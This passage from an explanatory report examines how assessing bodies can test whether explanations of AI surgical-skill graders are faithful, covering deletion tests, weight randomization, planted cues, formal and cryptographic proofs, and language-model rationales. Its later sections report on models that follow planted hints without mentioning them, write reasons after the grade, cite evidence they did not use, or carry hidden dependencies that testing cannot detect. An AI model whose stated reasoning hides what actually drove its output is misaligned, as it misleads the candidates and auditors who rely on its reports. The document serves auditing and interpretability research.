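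Šimić and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this area alone. They also delete readings in the reverse order, least important first, and measure the gap between the two curves. If the reverse order gave the needle clip an area of 0.68, the gap would be 0.35. With the bad replacement, the gap would be zero, which exposes the problem. Their combined index gives extra weight to differences at the start, where the predictions implied by the ranking are strongest, and accounts for how consistently a method separates important from unimportant readings across the dataset. They recommend using several replacements, weighted by how well each suits the model and data. This takes more computing, but it is the most useful advice available to an assessing body running deletion tests on motion data.

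A body could test a claim as specific as "four grasps" without artificial replacements by asking surgeons to record the same stitch with two, three and four grasps. Every recording would then show a real movement. Extra grasps take time, so the surgeons could not hold everything else constant. The body would therefore need many recordings and would have to compare ones of similar length.

### How the replacement changes the result

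In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how the choice of replacement for deleted image patches affects a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared four methods. Two filled the patch with black or white, using values ten standard deviations below or above the mean, which is outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but prevented the network from using the patch.

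The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random deletion order and three kinds of map: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and gradient attention rollout, which combines the output's sensitivities with attention weights from layer to layer.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
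| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beats random deletion by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three methods easily beat random deletion. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the methods perform close to random when patches are filled with a fixed value, though their figures support this much better for black patches than for white ones. They also warn that the network was right about only 57% of the scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate networks. Attention masking could work for a grading model that uses attention to combine moments, as SAIS does, but not for a network built only from filters, because it has no attention.

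Abeywickrama and colleagues repeated their deletion test on ConceptTime, which describes each segment by a list of shares, one per concept, that add up to 1. The test first replaced a deleted segment's shares with zeros, which no real segment could have. In November 2026 they reported two valid alternatives to zeros for the brain recordings: equal shares for every concept, and the average shares at that position in the training data.

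Under both replacements, ConceptTime's own ranking of the segments and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP, still did better than random deletion. With equal shares, the areas were 0.751 for ConceptTime's ranking, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for random order. These areas measure the classifier's accuracy over many recordings, not its probability for one. This suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of replacement, but the advantage over random order is small.

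ConceptTime ranks segments by how close each lies to the centre of a concept, without using the classifier. Yet it had the lowest area with equal shares, ahead of a method that uses the classifier's own sensitivities. A ranking can therefore do well on a deletion test without describing how the model reached its decision. The test also replaced concepts rather than the raw signal, which avoids impossible recordings but does not show whether a particular wave in the brain recording mattered.

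### Scores that follow the model's confidence

A deletion curve that starts lower has less area under it, even when removal reduces the model's output by the same proportion at every step. Suppose the model gives another clip a probability of only 0.45 for "low skill", half the needle clip's, and each later output is also half. The area under its curve is then 0.165 instead of 0.33, so its explanation looks twice as good.

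Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, found this effect in a system that detects pedestrians from a moving car. Across 600 detections in two datasets, the deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the strength of the detection before anything was removed. In one dataset, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. A naive reading of these areas would rate the explanations of the least confident detections as the most faithful.

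Correcting each curve by dividing it by its starting value becomes unstable when that value is close to zero. Florez-Zela instead compared the two datasets within bands of similar starting strength. In the three middle bands, explanations for one dataset were still 0.034 to 0.048 less faithful. An assessing body that compares explanations between hospitals should also match clips by starting strength, or it may mistake a model's lower confidence for a more faithful explanation.

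Deletion tests can also mislead when a model is very confident. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied networks that detect faked images. A good detector's output is so close to 1 that removing a patch hardly changes it, and an early deletion analysis ranked the detector's performance on different kinds of fake in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas replaced it with a simpler test, which removes each of 64 patches one at a time and checks whether the explanation map ranks the patches in the same order as their effects on the output. Grad-CAM's faithfulness on this test had a correlation of 0.94 with the detector's ability to spot each of 20 kinds of fake.

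If grading models behave similarly, their explanations will be least faithful where they grade worst, such as at a hospital with unfamiliar cameras. Nobody appears to have tested this on surgical video. Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that matter. In the model that needs three grasps for "low skill", removing any one of four grasps leaves the grade unchanged, so every segment would seem irrelevant.

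### Randomizing the model's weights

A faithful explanation has to depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test this. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the output backwards, and generates the saliency map again. This removes what the model learned, so the new map should look different. Some methods for photographs produced almost the same map, because they mostly traced the contents of the photograph. With motion data, the equivalent failure would be a map that highlights every fast movement of the instrument, regardless of how the model uses speed.

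In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran the test on electrocardiograms, which are more like a surgeon's motion data than photographs are. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and compared 12 attribution methods. To save computation, they randomized only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. For most methods, the correlation with the original maps fell quickly to nearly zero. For Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, it fell more slowly and did not reach that level.

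SmoothGrad had done best on a different test, which compared maps across networks that started from different random weights. Its maps had an average correlation of 0.82, while the figure for most methods was between 0.41 and 0.65. Part of that consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for every network. An assessing body should therefore be wary of a supplier who offers stable maps as evidence of faithfulness. Unstable maps are hard to interpret too, because two equally accurate networks may really rely on different parts of the signal.

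Passing the randomization test proves little about whether a method's explanations are faithful, though failing it is a serious mark against the method. If every map were reversed, so that the most important moments appeared as the least important, the correlations between maps would stay the same, and the reversed maps would pass whenever the originals did.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to handle the problem of blanks is to train a model on data that contains them. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the tester deletes the top-ranked parts from every training and test recording and trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletions, the top-ranked parts contained useful information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several popular methods did hardly better than random rankings.

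*AnchorMoE* (2026), which presents an interpretable time-series classifier, reverses this test. It keeps only the 20% of time steps that a method ranks highest, masks the rest, and trains the same network for every method. Higher accuracy indicates a more faithful explanation.

Retraining the network on blanked data gets it used to the blanks, but it also changes the model being tested. The new network's accuracy shows whether the remaining data still contain the answer, which may differ from whether the original network used the deleted part. If the original relied on grasps but the new one can predict the grade from completion time, accuracy will barely fall, and a faithful map will look useless. The pattern of blanks can also reveal the grade. If a map marks four short stretches in low-skill clips and one long stretch in the others, a new network could predict the grade from the blanks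 alone.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* alters the stretches of data that an explanation marks as important and measures the effect on a committee of independent "referee" classifiers. If several accurate classifiers lose accuracy, the stretch probably carries information about the class, but the classifier being explained may have been using something else.

ROAR also requires training many networks. Comparing one explanation method with random order at three amounts of deletion, with ten networks for each combination, takes 60 networks. On a dataset as small as JIGSAWS, the results would be very noisy. ROAR is best suited to choosing an explanation method for a large dataset, and it cannot establish whether the reason in one candidate's letter is true.

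### Planting a cue

If a tester builds the data herself, she knows where the answer lies. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents software that makes artificial recordings by adding a background n, such as random noise, to a distinctive feature f in a known place:

x = n + f

One class might contain a single smooth pulse and the other a burst of oscillation. The software records where each feature is and measures how much of an explanation falls inside it. The experiments in *AnchorMoE* use recordings of 128 readings with planted patterns of 16, so a map that spread importance evenly would put an eighth of it on a single pattern.

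Artificial data also solve the replacement problem. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), an early comparison that used random importance scores as its control, could replace deleted readings with fresh values from the process that generated the data, as Šimić and colleagues describe. This method can't be used on recordings of a surgeon's hands, because nobody has a process that generates such data.

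The planted cue is the right answer only if the model uses it. Baer warns that generating the data may leave other differences between the classes, such as in overall variability, and that a network may learn those instead. A faithful map would then miss the cue and score poorly. In one of the *AnchorMoE* datasets, a whole channel carries a faint offset that also differs between the classes, but the answer key omits it, so a faithful map of a model that used the offset would look wrong. Šimić and colleagues add that a good network may need only part of a planted feature.

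For an assessing body, planting a known cue is most useful for testing whether an explanation method can detect shortcuts. The body could put a small mark in the corner of every low-skill training video, train a copy of its model, and confirm that accuracy collapses when the mark is removed. The copy then certainly depends on the mark, and the body can check whether the explanation would reveal this to an examiner. A method that misses such an obvious mark should not be trusted to reveal that a model relies on a hospital's background. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution maps let people identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

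### Accurate grades do not vouch for the reasons

A supplier may object that all this is unnecessary if the model grades new candidates accurately. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, published a theorem against this in August. Let s(x) be the score from a sound model, and build a second one:

s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x)

Here v is a signal that is zero in every recording used for testing, and W is a large weight. For example, v might be the signature of a new camera that none of the test hospitals owns. The two models give identical outputs on the test data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and score on every other measure calculated from those outputs. Once a hospital starts using the new camera, the second model's grades go wrong. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that no test based only on inputs, outputs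 and labels from the test data can distinguish the two models better than chance. If the signal is very rare instead of absent, the measures differ, but only slightly in their experiments.

The paper presents its construction as showing what is possible, not what deployed models usually contain. Its measure of "explanation fidelity" is narrower than the name suggests because it compares a model's sensitivities with those of a reference model. On a clip from an old camera, both models reach the grade in the same way, and an explanation that leaves out the camera is true of both, so the theorem is better evidence about hidden dependence than about any single letter.

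Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding such a fault requires access to the model's structure. This is true for an auditor who has only the test data, but one who can submit her own recordings could also find the fault by trying the new camera, if she thought to. When a model's owner keeps the weights secret, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest auditing the model at the supplier's premises, depositing the weights with a third party, or using secure hardware that certifies which model it is running.

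### Proving that a reason is sufficient

A deletion test tries a limited number of altered recordings, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set S of measurements that guarantees the grade of recording x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S

If the rule is that three or more grasps mean "low skill", any three of the candidate's four grasps are a sufficient reason for that grade. In the pilots' decision tree, the answers along one path are a sufficient reason for the grade at the end of that path.

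For a neural network, finding such a reason requires a program called a solver. The solver starts with every measurement fixed, frees one, and searches for values of the free measurements that would change the grade. If it proves that no such values exist, the measurement stays free. Otherwise, the solver fixes it again. After the solver has tested each measurement once, those still fixed are enough to guarantee the grade, and none of them can be left out.

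The questions are hard for a solver to answer. In a common kind of network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 32 units have up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-and-off patterns. Solvers can rule out most of these in groups, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. With one question for each of the needle clip's 68,400 measurements, the search would take 19 hours even at one second per question, and for a large network the solver may never finish a single question. Grouping the readings into five segments would cut the number of questions to five but wouldn't make each one easy.

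Calculating bounds takes less computation. If every altered reading stays within a certain range, the program can work out a range for each unit in turn, and then for the output. When the whole output range lies on the "low skill" side, no alteration within those limits can change the grade. Fel's thesis presents EVA, which relies on this kind of verified analysis, as the first attribution method with formal guarantees. Simple bounds don't account for how quantities are related. If x lies between 1 and 3, a program that treats the two terms of x − x separately will report a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. Over many layers, this error can widen the ranges until the program can prove nothing.

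Impossible movements do less harm here than in a deletion test, because a guarantee over all values of the free readings covers every movement a surgeon could make. But they make the reason longer, since the solver has to keep a reading fixed even if changing it alters the grade only in motions no hand could produce.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

All of these tests require the tester to have the model that produced the grades. An owner could grade candidates with one model and explain the grades with another, much as Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an account that did not fit the refusal she received. The owner could also generate explanations under many settings and send the most convenient one.

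*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this without revealing the model. Before anyone submits a case, the owner publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but it prevents the owner from later substituting different ones. The settings of the explanation method are public or committed too. For each case, the owner then sends the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the recipient that the owner did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it.

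The explanation method is LIME. Its altered versions of the case are random, so a dishonest owner could keep drawing until it liked the result. In ExpProof the randomness comes from the sum of a number the owner has committed to and a number the recipient supplies, and neither side can steer it. The proof also saves time by checking LIME's answer instead of repeating the search for it. If l(w) is the error of the owner's fitted model and l(w*) the smallest possible error, optimization theory supplies a quantity g that is never above l(w*), so

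l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g

When the right-hand side is tiny, the fit must be close to the best one.

For standard LIME on a neural network, the owner needed up to 1.5 minutes to produce each proof on a server with 64 processors. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the recipient could check it in at most 0.12 seconds. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with a different outcome took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check.

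The models were very small. The networks had two layers of 16 units, the forests had five or six decision trees, and the data had between 14 and 23 inputs per person. A grading model could be that small if it worked from a short list of summary measurements, but not if it took in the needle clip, because connecting 68,400 readings to 16 units requires more than a million weights.

A valid proof shows that the owner ran LIME on the committed model, but not whether LIME's explanation describes that model well. Yadav and colleagues point out that an owner can train a model to give biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still succeed. Preventing this would take a further proof of how the owner trained the model. The commitment also doesn't establish that the recording was the candidate's own.

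Even so, CK could have used such a proof to check for herself that the explanation and the decision came from the same model, without relying on an authority or a court to inspect the trade secret.

### Who can run the tests

Most of these tests are out of the candidate's reach, and some are out of everyone's except the owner's.

| Test | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Running the model on altered clips | An outside auditor, or an examiner with suitable software |
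| Randomizing the weights | A copy of the model and the explanation software | The owner, or an auditor with a copy |
| Retraining after removal | The training recordings and their labels | In practice, only the owner |
| Planting a cue in the training data | The same, plus time to train copies | The owner, though anyone can test an explanation method on artificial data |
| Proving a sufficient reason | The weights and a solver | The owner, or an auditor with a copy |
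| Checking a cryptographic proof | The proof and the published commitment | The candidate |

An examiner could do a rough deletion test during an appeal if the assessing body gave her a tool for altering a few seconds of a clip and grading it again. She would need training to know that a changed grade might be an artifact of the alteration. An auditor can be more thorough. Grading all 32 versions of 200 clips takes 6,400 runs, or less than two hours at one second each, and the model's owner can keep the weights secret.

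The owner has to cooperate in every case, if only by answering the auditor's queries. The owner could also give her a better-behaved model than the one that grades candidates. A published commitment would also help here if each grade came with a proof that the committed model had produced it. Until such proofs are practical for large models, the auditor can ask for a fingerprint of the model file before the examination and check it against the copy she tests. She still has to rely on the owner's records, or on secure hardware, for evidence that the same file graded the needle clip.

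## Reasons written by language models

Deletion tests and solvers suit explanations that pick out parts of a recording. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images or video, explains a grade in sentences instead. Anyone can upload a clip, paste in the rubric and ask for a grade. For the needle clip, the reply might be "Low skill: the surgeon grasps the needle four times before driving it." A candidate needs no training to read this, but it could be false without her ever noticing.

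### How the model produces a grade and its reasons

The software first reduces the clip to a set of frames. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) gave their models 16 evenly spaced frames per video. For a 30-second clip, that is about one frame every two seconds, so a surgeon could let go of the needle and grasp it again between two frames. An encoder turns each frame into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the words of the prompt. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the frames, the prompt and the tokens already written.

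The order of the reply therefore matters. Let v be the video, q the prompt, r the reasons and y the grade. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability of the whole reply is

P(r, y | v, q) = P(r | v, q) · P(y | v, q, r)

If it writes the grade first, the probability is

P(y, r | v, q) = P(y | v, q) · P(r | v, q, y)

A rationale written after the grade cannot have influenced it. The model writes text that fits the clip and the words "low skill", and that text explains the grade correctly only if the same evidence shaped both. Reasoning written before the grade, known as chain of thought, can influence the grade because r appears in the last term of the first formula. But v and q also appear in that term, so the model can derive the grade directly from the video without using the reasoning.

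False reasons are especially hard to recognise when a language model writes them, because language models are trained to produce text that a person might have written. An importance map that highlights an empty corner of the operating theatre at least makes an examiner suspicious. But a language model that based its grade on the candidate's hospital would probably still write about needle handling, because surgical assessments usually do.

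### Close to chance on exercise videos

A model's reasons matter less if its grades are poor, and in early 2026 the grades were poor. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two families of open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on five datasets. For the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers in each class, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. For the sports scores, they used rank correlation.

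| Task | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position in still frames (balanced accuracy) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Following a guideline in exercise videos (balanced accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Errors in videos of gym lifts (balanced accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Figure skating elements (rank correlation) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Dives (rank correlation) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

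Gemini could often identify a body position in a photograph but could hardly tell whether someone in a video was exercising correctly. Replacing the skating and diving videos with moving stick figures, the closest thing in the study to sensor data, brought every model's correlation close to zero.

The models also graded too generously. On the still frames and the gym lifts, they judged far more performances correct than were, and their average scores for skating and diving were too high. Some of their written reasoning suggests why. One model wrote, "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." It inferred the position of the trunk from how squats usually look, although the sentence reads like an observation. A model that graded surgery this way could pass a candidate whose clip shows four grasps and describe a secure grip that she never had.

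The wording of the prompt also affected the models' answers. Monte e Freitas and colleagues described each exercise either by what a correct performance looks like ("The trunk should be parallel to the calf") or by the corresponding error. On two datasets, the models labelled more performances correct when the prompt described correct performance. On the gym lifts, where the task was to detect errors, the effect was reversed. Numerical scores changed much less. An assessing body that rewrote "fewer than three grasps" as "three or more grasps" in its prompt might therefore change its pass rate without changing the standard.

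Problems remained even when the models only had to choose the better of two performances, a task in which neither leniency nor wording could help them much. Gemini chose correctly for 80% of the still-frame pairs but for only 51% to 62% of the video pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The models did considerably better on dives and skating elements that were far apart in quality, so they had some ability to judge movement, but a pass mark matters most to candidates who are close to it.

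### Newer tests

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. The most relevant later test is SurgKnowBench, from *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it this year, according to *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026). In one of its tasks, models rate surgeons' skill in gallbladder removals on a five-level scale. Among 17 models, the best agreement with the human ratings was 0.143, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common rating gave an average error of 0.63 points, lower than any model's.

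Some models also gave dangerously lenient assessments. Before clipping anything in a gallbladder removal, surgeons check three criteria to make sure they have identified the right structures. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often marked these criteria as met when the human annotators had not. It was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for random answers.

Zhang and colleagues then gave models a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines and videos, along with a tool that outlines regions in an image. With these tools, agreement on skill rose for two of the five models compared and fell for the other three. On the safety criteria, models sometimes abandoned a correct reading of the image in favor of text from a guideline. A rationale that cites a guideline will look better to an examiner, but this evidence gives her no reason to trust the grade more.

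SurgKnowBench is newer than most of the models it tests, though, and Maier points out that the agent experiments left out the most capable current models. Evidence on stronger models comes from general tests. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions about text and images that test whether models answer correctly every time. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress by leading models over the past six months but is still collecting everyday questions that they get wrong.

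*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on tasks that require a person to look repeatedly, such as counting regions and tracing connected shapes. Among leading models in July, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while people averaged 96%. Both models now have successors, and the exam does not involve grading a performance. But counting grasps also requires following a small object and keeping a tally, so an assessing body should test whether a model can do this before relying on its count.

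A model trained on expert ratings can grade much better without writing anything. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 220 videos of medical students suturing. It assigned 85% of 46 videos of other students to the correct one of three skill classes, and its total scores correlated at 0.91 with the raters'. The model compares each video with the rubric's descriptions of good and bad work, such as "Fluid moves with instruments and no awkwardness". An assessing body could print the closest description in a candidate's letter, but that would only restate the score in words.

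### HieroAction and the training of written assessments

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HieroAction*, trained a vision-language model to write structured assessments of diving, figure skating and artistic swimming. The model first describes the scene, then divides the performance into parts and says what each part is, then assesses them, and finally gives its answer. It learned this format from example assessments, which a language model had reworded for variety. A second stage of training had it write eight assessments of each performance and rewarded the better ones:

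R = 0.1 · R_format + 0.3 · R_timing + 0.3 · R_action + 0.3 · R_score

R_format is 1 if the four stages appear in the right order. The other terms measure how accurately the model locates the parts in time and names them, and how close its quality and difficulty scores are to the official ones.

None of these terms depends on whether the assessment is true. If a diver lost points for a large splash but the model's explanation gave bent knees as the reason, the model would still get the full reward as long as the timings, names and scores were right. Wu and colleagues also mention rewarding the quality of the explanation, but the formula has no term for it.

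Wu and colleagues evaluate how well their system recognises the action, how accurate its scores are and how good its text is, but not whether the text is faithful. The system's accuracy is also in dispute. Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, whereas Monte e Freitas and colleagues describe the system as better than untrained vision-language models but worse than specialised graders.

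Research on driving gives reason to doubt that rewarding accuracy is enough to make a model's justifications match its output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that the models that best predicted a vehicle's path were among the most likely to write justifications that did not fit it. Training for accuracy made the justifications somewhat more consistent than imitation alone had. A method that rewarded consistency directly made them more consistent still, but lowered driving accuracy by about 5%. HieroAction's formula includes no such reward.

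### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most evidence on whether written reasoning reflects what drives an answer comes from experiments with hints. The experimenter asks a language model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, trace this work to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that language models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their reasons.

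In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When these models used a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%, a figure that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also cites. An examiner who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the hint's influence.

Newer results vary widely between models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures hidden influence as

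hidden influence = F · (1 − M)

where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and M is the share of those answers whose reasoning records it. When the user stated a preference openly, M for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was 0.15 at low reasoning effort and 0.82 at high effort, while F stayed about the same. If F were 0.3, hidden influence would fall from about 26% of answers to 5%. The model was just as easily swayed, but its reasoning recorded this more often. Some of the rise may come from the measurement, because a longer text gives the judge more chances to find a mention. On several other models, M hardly changed with effort.

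The written reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards.

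An assessing body could run a hint test on its own grader. It might add a line to the prompt saying that the programme director expects this trainee to fail, grade 200 clips with and without that line, and count how many grades change and how many rationales mention the director. The test finds only the influences that someone thought to plant, so a rationale that mentions the director might still omit another influence, such as the hospital.

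### When a model needs its reasoning

Results from tests with hints may not generalize, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without needing to reason. In a long calculation, it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

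Their own experiments give this view some support. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematical solution and let the model finish 50 times from there. The importance of a step is

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching the model's original final answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. Solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed this chance. Solutions to easy problems did so less often, presumably because the model could have answered without the text.

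But the important steps were hard to recognise. In one solution, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, nothing changed. The second time, it found a wrong sign, and the chance of a correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions and tried to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but far worse than was possible given the noise in the measurements. Extra training helped them mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Surgeons might do better on a surgical rationale, but Du and colleagues did not test people.

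Larger models also depended less on their reasoning. The smallest model was likely to be right from the first step onwards in 25% of solutions, compared with 39% for the largest. As graders improve, written reasoning may therefore be necessary only for the harder clips.

Grading the needle clip might require written reasoning if the model keeps a tally of grasps, but not if it reaches the grade by recognising the hospital. An auditor can get a first indication of whether the reasoning is needed by comparing the accuracy of grades given with and without it. Monte e Freitas and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked models to describe a performance in detail before judging it. This produced no reliable gain, and the versions built to reason at length did better than the ordinary ones on some datasets and worse on others. On those tasks, the written reasoning apparently did little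 to improve the grades.

### Correct citations that the answer did not need

Some models attach a time and a box in the video frame to each step of their reasoning, so that a reader can look at the cited spot. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested whether the answers depended on those spots. They trained small models to cite evidence in two kinds of video, artificial scenes of colliding objects and real scenes of people and animals. They blacked out the spots a model had cited, ran the model again, and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

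| What they blacked out | Answers lost | Answers lost in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, artificial scenes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, real scenes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Cited objects in every frame, real scenes | 10.2% | 5.5% |

In the real scenes, blacking out the cited boxes made almost no difference. The usual check on citations would have missed this, because object-detection software confirmed the cited boxes far more often than it would have confirmed random ones.

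One explanation is that the models found the same evidence in frames they had not cited. A citation covered about two of the 16 frames, but the cited object was visible in 14, and removing it from all 14 had a clear effect. The training may also have contributed, because it paired the same observations with both right and wrong answers. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy could not separate these explanations. A large effect would not prove that a model used its written reasoning either, since models that wrote no reasoning depended on the same evidence in the artificial scenes.

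The needle clip should suit this test better than the real scenes did. The needle is visible throughout, but each grasp lasts only a moment, so the model can't find that grasp in other frames. An auditor would have to black out all four cited grasps together, since three are enough for a low-skill rating.

### The needle clip, sentence by sentence

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) checks whether a written rationale about an image fits the decision, whether the image supports it, and whether changing the rationale would change the decision. A candidate can do the first two checks herself, but the third requires the model. The table applies these checks to sentences a vision-language model might write about the needle clip.

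| Sentence | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| "The surgeon grasps the needle at 3, 9, 16 and 24 seconds." | The candidate, by watching the clip |
| "Three or more grasps count as low skill." | The candidate, by reading the rubric |
| "Her movements are hesitant." | Nobody, unless the rubric defines hesitation, though a second examiner can give an opinion |
| "The repeated grasps were the main reason for the grade." | An auditor with the model, in part |
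| "Her hospital had no influence on the grade." | An auditor can find an influence but cannot rule out every one |
| "The grade reflects a careful weighing of her strengths and weaknesses." | Nobody, because no agreed finding would show it to be false |

The model wrote all six sentences in the same confident style, and the first two make the rest seem more credible. Asking the model whether her hospital mattered won't help, because its answer would be generated text with the same problem.

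If the model reasons before it grades, an auditor can test the claim about the main reason in two stages. She first changes "four grasps" to "two grasps" in the reasoning, corrects the list of times to match, and lets the model continue from there. If the grade stays at "low skill", the written count probably had little effect on it. If the grade changes, she still has to find out where the count came from, because the model might have recognised a hospital with many beginners and written "four" without detecting four grasps. This second stage requires clips from the same hospital with different numbers of grasps. If the model writes its reasons after the grade, only the second stage is possible, because editing the reasons cannot change the grade.

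An assessing body can avoid much of this work by not using the language model to assign the grade. AnalyticScore, the system for scoring school answers, uses language models only to detect what an answer contains, and discards their reasoning. For the needle clip, the model would list the times of the grasps, and a written rule would convert the number of grasps into a grade. The candidate's letter would then need only the first two sentences in the table.

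## What goes wrong when the reasons cannot be checked

Many explanations go beyond facts that a candidate can count, so she cannot find out whether they are true. The model may rely on a shortcut that nobody notices. The assessing body may pick the reason that suits it, or an examiner may let a wrong grade stand because the reason sounded right. The candidate may spend months practising something that has little to do with skill.

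### Wrong low grades for novices and experts

*Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examines whether SAIS, the video grader trained at USC, misjudges some surgeons more often than others. "Underskilling" means a low grade on a clip that human raters had judged high-skill. The paper measures it by the share of the model's low grades that agreed with the raters. The table gives this share for novices and for experts (surgeons with more than 100 robotic operations).

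| Skill and hospital | Low grades that were right, novices | Low grades that were right, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 71% | 75% |
| Needle driving, USC | 85% | 75% |
| Needle driving, Houston Methodist | 57% | 80% |

At Houston Methodist, 43% of the low grades that novices received for needle driving were wrong, compared with 20% for experts. Only five surgeons there supplied clips, so one or two people may account for much of the gap. At St. Antonius, the error rate for needle handling varied with prostate size. There, 20% of low grades were wrong in operations on smaller prostates, compared with 7% in operations on larger ones.

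A gap in this measure does not always mean that the model treats one group more harshly. Let π be the share of a group's clips that deserve a low grade, s the share of those clips that the model grades low, and f the share of good clips that it wrongly grades low. The share of low grades that are right is

sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

In the researchers' data, 65% of novices' clips and 45% of experts' clips were low-skill. If that also holds for needle driving at USC, a model could have identical error rates for both groups and still be less reliable when it gave experts low grades. If 85% of its low grades for novices were correct, only 71% of those for experts would be. The experts' actual figure was 75%, so the gap is no evidence that the model marked down experts' good work more often. For needle handling, by the same calculation, error rates that gave novices 71% would give experts about 52%,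 but the experts' actual figure was 75%. The model was apparently much less accurate on novices than the four-point difference suggests.

Kiyasseh and colleagues considered whether SAIS was using experience as a shortcut, for example by recognising the effortless movements of experts instead of applying the criteria. They retrained it on equal numbers of low-skill and high-skill clips from novices and experts, and the gap remained. SAIS was therefore probably not using this shortcut, but the cause of the gap is still unknown. An importance map for one clip could hardly have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by sorting hundreds of grades by group and comparing them with the raters' grades.

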